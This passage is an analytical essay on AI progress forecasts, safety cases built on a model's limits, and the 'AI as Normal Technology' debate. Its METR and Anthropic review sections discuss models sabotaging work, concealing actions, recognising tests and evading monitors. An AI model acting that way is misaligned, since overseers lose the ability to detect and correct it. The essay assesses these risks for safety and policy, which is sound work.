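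The AI 2027 team has partly accepted the argument about experiments. In August it changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which makes very fast progress less likely. METR's report is evidence against a severe bottleneck so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

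The authors answer the objection about commerce and government by saying that they are forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This answers the objection but makes the forecast conditional. Because companies or governments may slow development, the chance that an automated coder will actually arrive by a given date is probably lower than the forecast probability.

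The November update drew a different objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were revising their forecasts too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, not whether AI researchers could then quickly build a system that outperforms experts in every field. People who expect slow progress often think this second step will depend on collecting data from the world outside AI companies, and METR's report contains no evidence against that view.

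The update does treat the two milestones separately. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but give only about even odds that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive by the end of that year. But their model still assumes that progress in AI research carries over to other work, which is the assumption Tadepalli disputes. Davidson, who also distinguishes the two questions, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this would cause an explosive rise in AI capabilities.

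Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. In Cotra's simple model, labour multiplied by experimental compute must rise ninefold for software progress to triple. If experimental compute had doubled relative to its earlier trend, labour would need to rise only 4.5-fold, so AI would be helping researchers half as much as Cotra's calculation suggests.

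The model's record is another reason for doubt. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by now. In the simulated futures where this happened, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Those futures come from an extreme part of a model that had just failed, and may be less reliable than the rest. The forecasters acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they have not established why. They expect a date later than February 2027, partly because of the simpler extrapolations.

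### Whether frequent revision is a fault

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates three times in 2026. Forecasters should change their probabilities when they learn something new, so these changes alone don't show that the forecasts are worthless. The revisions would count against the forecasts if they were predictable in advance, or too large or too small for the new evidence.

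If a forecaster says 50% today but expects to say 60% next month, they already have a reason to say 60%. For an honest probability, the expected next value is therefore the present one. This also determines how much the probability should move in total. Let p be the first probability and p₁ the next. Because the expected value of p₁ is p,

E[(p₁ − p)²] = E[p₁²] − p²

where E means the expected value. The same holds for each later step. When we add the steps together, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the expected square of the final probability minus p². The final probability is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is p. The expected total of the squared changes is therefore

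p − p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives an event successive probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and then the event happens, so its probability becomes 1. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.23. The expected total for a starting probability of 0.5 is 0.25, so this forecaster changed their mind by about the right amount, although they reversed direction once.

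If a forecaster went from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and finally 1, the squared changes would total 2.27, about nine times the expected 0.25, and the forecaster probably overreacts to news. If another went from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the total would be only 0.05. A forecaster who did this on many questions would be reacting too slowly, even though the steady movement looks more sensible. A single question is weak evidence in either case, because the expected total, p(1 − p), is an average over everything that might have happened.

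The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to median dates. A median can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster is honest. Suppose that an AI milestone has about a 16% chance of arriving in each year until it arrives. The median is then always about four years away. A forecaster in April 2025 would give a median of April 2029, and a year later, if the milestone had not arrived, would give April 2030. The probability of arrival by April 2029 would fall from 50% to about 40%. That fall balances the 16% chance that the milestone would have arrived during the year and raised the probability to 100%. The later medians of 2025 are therefore not, by themselves, a sign of bad forecasting.

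The 4% from Kokotajlo's model is the probability of a fixed event, so the rule does apply to it. The expected total of squared changes from 4% is 0.038, but a jump from 4% to 50% is a squared change of 0.21. A well-calibrated forecast of 4% has at most an 8% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would imply that the event was more than 4% likely to begin with. If METR's estimate is about right, either something unlikely happened or, more probably, the model assigned too much probability to slower progress.

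A reader who took the 4% at face value should also have found METR's report hard to believe. Raising a probability from 4% to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The forecasters may already have doubted their model more than the 4% suggests, which would make their large revision more reasonable. In that case, readers of the August forecast would have needed to know how large those doubts were.

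Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that much of the November revision should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. If he is right, part of the revision was predictable, which is a fault under the test for honest revision. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are now overreacting.

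Forecasters can make their revisions easier to judge by saying in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's employees four times as productive, but wrote that they would radically shorten their forecasts if they came to believe it.

The AI Futures Project also publishes enough of its distributions for others to track how the probability of a fixed event changes. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. Comparing these with his later probabilities for those dates would be a fairer test than comparing his medians.

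## Safety arguments that rest on a model's limits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, which is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inability arguments from arguments that outside controls would stop a harmful model and from arguments that a capable model can be trusted.

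An inability argument doesn't require knowing a model's goals or how well its safeguards work. But its central premise is that the model lacks certain capabilities, so AI progress can make it obsolete sooner than most other safety arguments.

### From the main claim to the test scores

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out an inability argument about cyberattacks step by step in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The template's main claim is that a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk in the setting where its developer deploys it.

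The developer first lists risk models, which describe who might use the AI model to cause harm and how, and makes a sub-claim about each, such as that the AI model cannot enable an unskilled criminal to break into a company's network. The main claim follows only if the list is complete. If the developer drew up the list when AI models could only answer questions, it may leave out what a team of AI agents can do on its own, and the main claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

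Testing a sub-claim directly would mean attacking a real company, so the developer uses proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. The developer assumes that any model able to cause the harm could also do the proxy task, and concludes that a model that can't do the task can't cause the harm. The argument is valid, but its premise is false if a model can cause the harm without the skill that the task tests.

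A developer loses its evidence of safety when a model passes the proxy task, but the model is not necessarily dangerous, because real attacks may require much more. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with language models did no better than novices without them, although a model had already matched specialists on a virology test.

The developer must also decide which tools and instructions the model gets during the test, and how much extra training it gets. A low score is reassuring only if attackers could not get much better performance from the same model. This can stop being true after release even if the model doesn't change, because better surrounding software can greatly raise a model's score, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it when better tools appear and restrict access if necessary. If the developer has published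 the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can train the model further and the developer can't recall it.

Finally, the developer needs enough test results. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a proxy task. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 20 failures would be (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 14%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.86¹⁰).

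The argument needs all four premises to be true: the list is complete, the proxy tasks are necessary for the harm, the test conditions are strong enough, and the results are reliable. If the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so the main claim is at least 80% likely. To guarantee 99% this way, the developer's doubts about the four premises must total no more than 1%, an average of 0.25% each.

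### Keeping a safety case up to date

Developers in other industries usually finish a safety case before a system goes into use and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) argues that this won't work for AI, because models, their surroundings and people's understanding of the risks keep changing. It proposes a partly automated system for keeping safety cases up to date, based on two techniques from the self-driving car industry.

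The first technique is to write the argument so that software can check whether its claims still match the current system. The second is to attach safety performance indicators to the claims. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, such as a model's success rate on the practice network with the newest tools. If the measurement passes the limit, the software flags the claim, and people review it along with any conclusions that depend on it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on the cyber template.

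An indicator can serve as an expiry condition that someone checks regularly, or as an earlier warning if its threshold is set lower. But it can't warn about a risk nobody listed, and it becomes less useful as the test behind it saturates. People still have to judge whether an old proxy task is relevant to a new kind of system.

Periodic reports are a slower way to update a safety case. Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, published in mid-August 2026, described the situation on 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after 15 July. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the leading time horizon would have roughly doubled by then. The reviews could still establish whether the July models were safe, but any conclusion about the November models needed another premise.

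### How large a safety margin must be

A developer can turn a forecast of AI progress into a rule by adopting a threshold policy. The policy specifies a dangerous level of capability, a lower warning level, and how often the developer will test its models. A test result at or above the warning level triggers stronger safeguards. The gap between the two levels should give the developer time to act.

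The necessary margin depends on how quickly the capability grows. Let K be the danger level, W the warning level and d the doubling time. The developer tests every T months and needs another L months to analyse the results and put the safeguards in place. In the worst case, its best model is just below the warning level at one test. The developer won't notice that its models have passed that level until T months later, and the safeguards won't be ready until L months after that. The margin must therefore satisfy

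K/W ≥ 2^((T + L)/d)

This is the formula for a premise's expiry date, rearranged to give a threshold instead of a date. Suppose that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous and that L is two months:

| Time between tests | Margin if d is 7 months | Warning level | Margin if d is 3.6 months | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 24 hours | 2.6-fold | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 2.2-fold | 18 hours | 4.7-fold | 8.6 hours |
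| 12 months | 4-fold | 10 hours | 14.8-fold | 2.7 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the necessary margin, so a policy that was adequate when it was written can quickly become unsafe. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs two months to respond, and chose a 2.2-fold margin when the doubling time was seven months. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, a model just below the warning level could have a dangerous successor after 4.1 months (3.6 × log₂2.2), almost two months before the next test. More frequent testing would reduce the necessary margin, but even with continuous testing, the developer would need a margin of about 1.5-fold to cover the two-month response time.

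The margin must be larger if a model can improve after release. If new tools could double a model's horizon, the 4.7-fold margin would have to rise to 9.3-fold, which would lower the warning level to 4.3 hours. The test must also be reliable at the warning level. A warning level of 18 hours would have been useless with METR's tasks of May 2026, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

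A large margin can be wasteful if progress is slow. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would take 15.6 months to rise from a warning level of 8.6 hours to 40 hours. The developer would have its safeguards ready about eight to 14 months before it needed them, and its customers might face unnecessary restrictions during that time.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. When a new model has more than twice the horizon of the previous one, as happened in early 2026, it can use up a 2.2-fold margin at once. Testing every new model before anyone uses it solves much of this problem, provided the developer is willing to delay the model until the safeguards are ready.

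Anthropic's first threshold policy, published in September 2023, used a margin of this kind, measured in effective compute. Effective compute estimates how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would need to match a model's performance. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with the warning level set sixfold below the level of concern. A model just below the warning level at one test would still have a factor of 1.5 to spare after a fourfold increase. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time limit to six months. Over six months, capability measured by time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

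A policy also depends on whether the developer will follow it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Nathan Calvin objects that in the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility could let Anthropic correct a badly chosen threshold, but it also makes the policy less useful to forecasters, who can no longer assume that a particular test result will lead to a particular action.

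### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in its earlier models, but could not do so for Opus 4 without further study. It did rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold, which would have required even stronger measures.

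This decision put the burden of proof on the claim that Opus 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, it would have had weaker safeguards in the meantime. That would have been risky, because OpenAI's o3 had already matched expert virologists on a test, years before most forecasters expected a model to do so.

Once a developer can no longer rely on a model's limits, its safety case depends on its safeguards working, and that premise can prove false even without further AI progress. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

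### What METR agreed with in October 2025

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its models, so readers can follow one inability argument over a year. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Bowman, the lead author, had warned in 2021 against understating what models can do.

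The report made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
- It could not reliably conceal what it was doing on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment are premises about the model's capabilities, but the claim about goals is not, since a very capable model might also have harmless goals.

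In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the claim about reliability and mostly accepted the other two. It agreed that the risk was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of Opus 4's "limited capabilities". METR had also seen non-public evidence and considered Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

METR doubted the exact limit on Opus 4's reliability. It thought the model might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 answers. This did not change METR's conclusion, because such a system would be impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would require.

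METR also asked, in effect, for expiry conditions when it recommended that Anthropic say more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion. Anthropic did limit its conclusion to Opus 4 and other models within a stated scope. This limit mattered because METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May 2026. Anthropic could hardly have claimed that this model, too, was unreliable beyond tens of minutes.

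### Weaker evidence in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had trouble showing what its models could not do. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

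In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR thought the survey Anthropic used provided little evidence of this, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, long before it could do all of the research itself.

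The similarity of the respondents matters more than the missing response, because sixteen colleagues who use the same model at the same company are likely to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers carry about as much information as two independent ones (16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9).

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Their absence is good evidence only if a company or laboratory that had automated its research would probably have told the public.

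METR soon had the same difficulty in its own tests. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended task, and because the results fitted the existing trend. The conclusion therefore depended partly on extrapolation, which is less reliable than a test that the model clearly fails.

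METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The information may well have been accurate, but outsiders could check less of it than if METR had relied on its own tests.

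### The October 2026 review

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a longer argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The report again begins with capability, claiming that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then argues that known misalignment would do little harm and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases the claim about undetected misalignment on experience with earlier models, the way it trained the new ones and its tests of their behaviour. Finally, the report argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

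Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also listed several ways it could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thought.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

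Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Other evidence inside the company might have answered some of their criticisms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic had announced a change that could address the lack of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it cannot publish all of its safety evidence without helping malicious people or competitors. METR can now examine more of the evidence, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement of what remains confidential. Ajeya Cotra objects to this kind of reliance on private judgement in *Evidence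 about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies seldom make standard safety claims that outsiders can clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

In its November review of the section on automated research, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model can pass that threshold and still be safe because the threshold leaves a margin, but the delay before METR published this finding was long enough to use up a twofold margin. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should also report results against the old one so that readers can tell whether the models or the threshold changed.

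### The same conclusion with weaker support

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews, but its reasons and confidence changed in ways that the ratings alone mostly don't reflect.

A simple model shows how much a steady conclusion can hide. Suppose that a model is unsafe only if it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and its alignment and safeguards are both inadequate. Let c be the probability that its capabilities are too limited, and a the probability that alignment or safeguards would be enough if they weren't. If these are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe is

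(1 − c)(1 − a)

If c is 98% and a is 80%, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.4%. If AI progress lowers c to 80%, that chance rises to 4%. If reviewers also find problems with the safeguards and lower a to 50%, it reaches 10%. A reviewer could say in all three cases that the model is probably safe, even though the chance that it is unsafe has grown 25-fold. These figures are illustrative, since METR did not publish probabilities of this kind.

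If the inability argument no longer holds, c falls to zero and the probability that the AI model is safe is a. Someone who relies on a "low" rating should therefore ask for a forecast of how likely the model is to remain safe if it becomes capable enough to cause the harm. The October review gives little reason to forecast a high probability, because METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limits.

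The two kinds of protection may also weaken together. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, which would make good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Progress would then lower both c and a, and more of the same tests would not restore the developer's confidence in either.

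## AI as Normal Technology: an argument about the pace of effects

A safety argument that relies on a model's limits gets weaker as models improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think new capabilities should do little to weaken their argument about AI's effects. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades, because people and organisations change slowly no matter how fast the models improve.

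Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

### From a new method to an effect

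Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, divides the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | A capable model may still be unreliable |
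| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, adds that the tasks easiest to test tend to be the least like complex professional work.

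Adapting to a new technology can be the slowest stage. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of electrification, which took 40 years to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Some organisations hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious.

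Narayanan's slides also separate access to AI from its use. They report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about 25% more done in those hours. These figures show that use is low, but they don't show that it is growing slowly. If the share of work hours started at 3.5% and doubled every year, it would reach 56% in four years.

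Jobs may also change less than the tasks within them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and the reason is apparently not any known skill at which radiologists beat AI. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of AI's skill at reading scans would have poorly predicted radiologists' employment.

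### Which premises depend on capability

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) tells readers that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make them more sceptical of the thesis. The reason is that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, which therefore can't remove them by improving their own design. But a footnote admits that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. At least some of the premises must therefore depend on capability:

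| Premise | Could a more capable AI system make it false? |
|---|---|
| AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it | No |
| Liability, regulation and professional codes restrict how people use AI | Not directly, but lawmakers can change the rules |
| New products need testing in the real world | Partly, if systems can learn enough elsewhere |
| People and organisations need time to adapt | Partly, if AI can do some of the adapting |
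| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting or persuasion | Yes |
| People can control AI without first solving alignment | Yes |

The testing premise is that AI systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions to learn from their failures, as Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Cotra suggests that this limit could weaken if systems could apply skills learned in simulations to the real world.

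The premise about forecasting is the closest to expiring. AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters by July 2026. That does not refute the prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple software. Nobody can tell exactly what would refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful. A usable expiry condition would specify a margin, a number of questions and a human team.

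Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse depends more on AI's capabilities than their view of jobs does. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they noted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse relies instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. A new model can change the balance between attackers and defenders in a day. Someone can therefore accept their argument about slow economic effects and reject the one about risk, as the journalist Derek Thompson does.

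### If AI does the work of adoption

Adopting an AI system requires people to connect it to a company's records, rewrite procedures, train staff and check the results. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, it could also do much of this adoption work.

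A simple model shows how much that would matter. Suppose that adoption would take T₀ years without AI's help, that AI can do a fraction f of the work, and that it does this part s times as fast. If the steps follow one another, adoption takes

T = T₀ × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose adoption would take 30 years at human speed (T₀) and AI works ten times as fast as people. Adoption then takes about 22 years if AI can do 30% of the work, about 14 years at 60%, and less than six at 90%. The claim that adoption takes decades, meaning at least 20 years, becomes false once AI can do more than about 37% of the work. However fast AI becomes, adoption can't take less than T₀ × (1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI can do, because the rest of the work still proceeds at human speed.

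The main question is therefore how large that remainder is. It includes patients' reactions to a drug over several years, votes in a legislature and a court's decision about who is liable. Some of these delays still depend on capability. For instance, f would rise if computer simulations could replace part of a drug trial. Managers' decisions may not be a fixed delay either. In an interview that *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses, Narayanan seems to imagine that chief executives could hand most of a company's big decisions to future AI systems.

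Better product design can also remove a delay without any help from AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The guide treats this as evidence that diffusion is slow, but it also reports that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI removed the delay by making the choice for users, who did not need decades to learn a new habit.

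### What the evidence on pace can settle

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern if writing code was never the main bottleneck.

If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and release software 1.3 times as often, the same formula implies that coding originally took about 36% of the work of a release, since 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 is about 0.77, or 1/1.3. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough illustration, because the 180% increase is the upper end of the study's estimates and measures activity rather than speed, and because some teams may have made bigger releases instead of more of them.

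The gap between activity and releases may exist because companies haven't reorganised their testing and approval, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Or AI may not yet be good enough at testing code and deciding what to build, in which case a better model could close the gap without any change in the organisation. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by tracking companies that upgrade their models without changing their procedures. A lack of capability is harder to invoke for the download figure, because users have limited time for new software however good the AI that wrote it.

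Broader evidence so far also fits slow diffusion. Todd found little effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a November talk to historians, describes people adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". However, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, so at least some customers are adopting AI quickly.

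None of this distinguishes well between the rival views. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is normal. Someone who expects sudden change in 2028 also expects a fairly ordinary 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", so better evidence will come from years for which the two views make different predictions.

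### What changed in 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They kept the central claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. They also still favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

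The new article sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously. They criticise those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to protect them.

A sceptic of the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases might point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they want an analysis of bottlenecks to also ask how regulators and researchers could make trials faster. If such reforms succeed, effects will arrive sooner, and Kapoor and colleagues' prediction of slow change will become less accurate because people followed their advice.

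Kapoor and colleagues also give recursive self-improvement far more attention than before, though their research priorities have changed more clearly than their forecast. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had said little about it because they didn't think it could overcome external bottlenecks. In 2026 it is the subject of the lab's first research question. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from that of most people who forecast it, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

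Kapoor and Narayanan's view of capabilities seems to have changed. In 2024 they wrote that developers might already have finished scaling up language models, and that automating science was not "within reach". In May 2026, with three colleagues, they examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. They criticised Google for not releasing the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines, or the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods. By November they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

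Kapoor and colleagues still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. METR's finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks doesn't contradict this, since both kinds of performance can rise while the gap widens. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with new models. If an agent wrote an acceptable paper, it would show that their claim about open-ended research no longer held, but not that organisations would adopt AI any faster.

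### Whether to put numbers on catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a probability deserves trust if it comes from a suitable reference class, a tested theory or forecasters with a relevant track record, and that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have none of these. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases of people building advanced AI and no tested theory of what would happen next.

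Forecasters' track records don't show which estimates of long-run risk to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with those estimates. Waiting would not help much either. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives until then, that will favour the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97). It would take about 100 independent cases without an extinction to cast doubt on the 3% figure, since the chance of seeing none would be 5% if that figure were right (0.97¹⁰⁰).

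Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who avoid numbers are still judging how likely an event is. An adviser who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may mean 1%, while the minister who hears it thinks of 20%. Nobody can score the word for accuracy afterwards. Scoring is a weak advantage for an event that can happen only once, but numbers also let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. For example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be higher than the chance by 2100.

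In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but that they aim to describe the "median outcome". A median of decades implies a probability of about 50% that the change from AI will take at least that long.

A second reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose that a safeguard would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

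p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means that p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the safeguard on these grounds is acting as if p were lower, whether or not it names a number. It may have other reasons, however, such as doubts about whether the safeguard works or concern for people's liberty.

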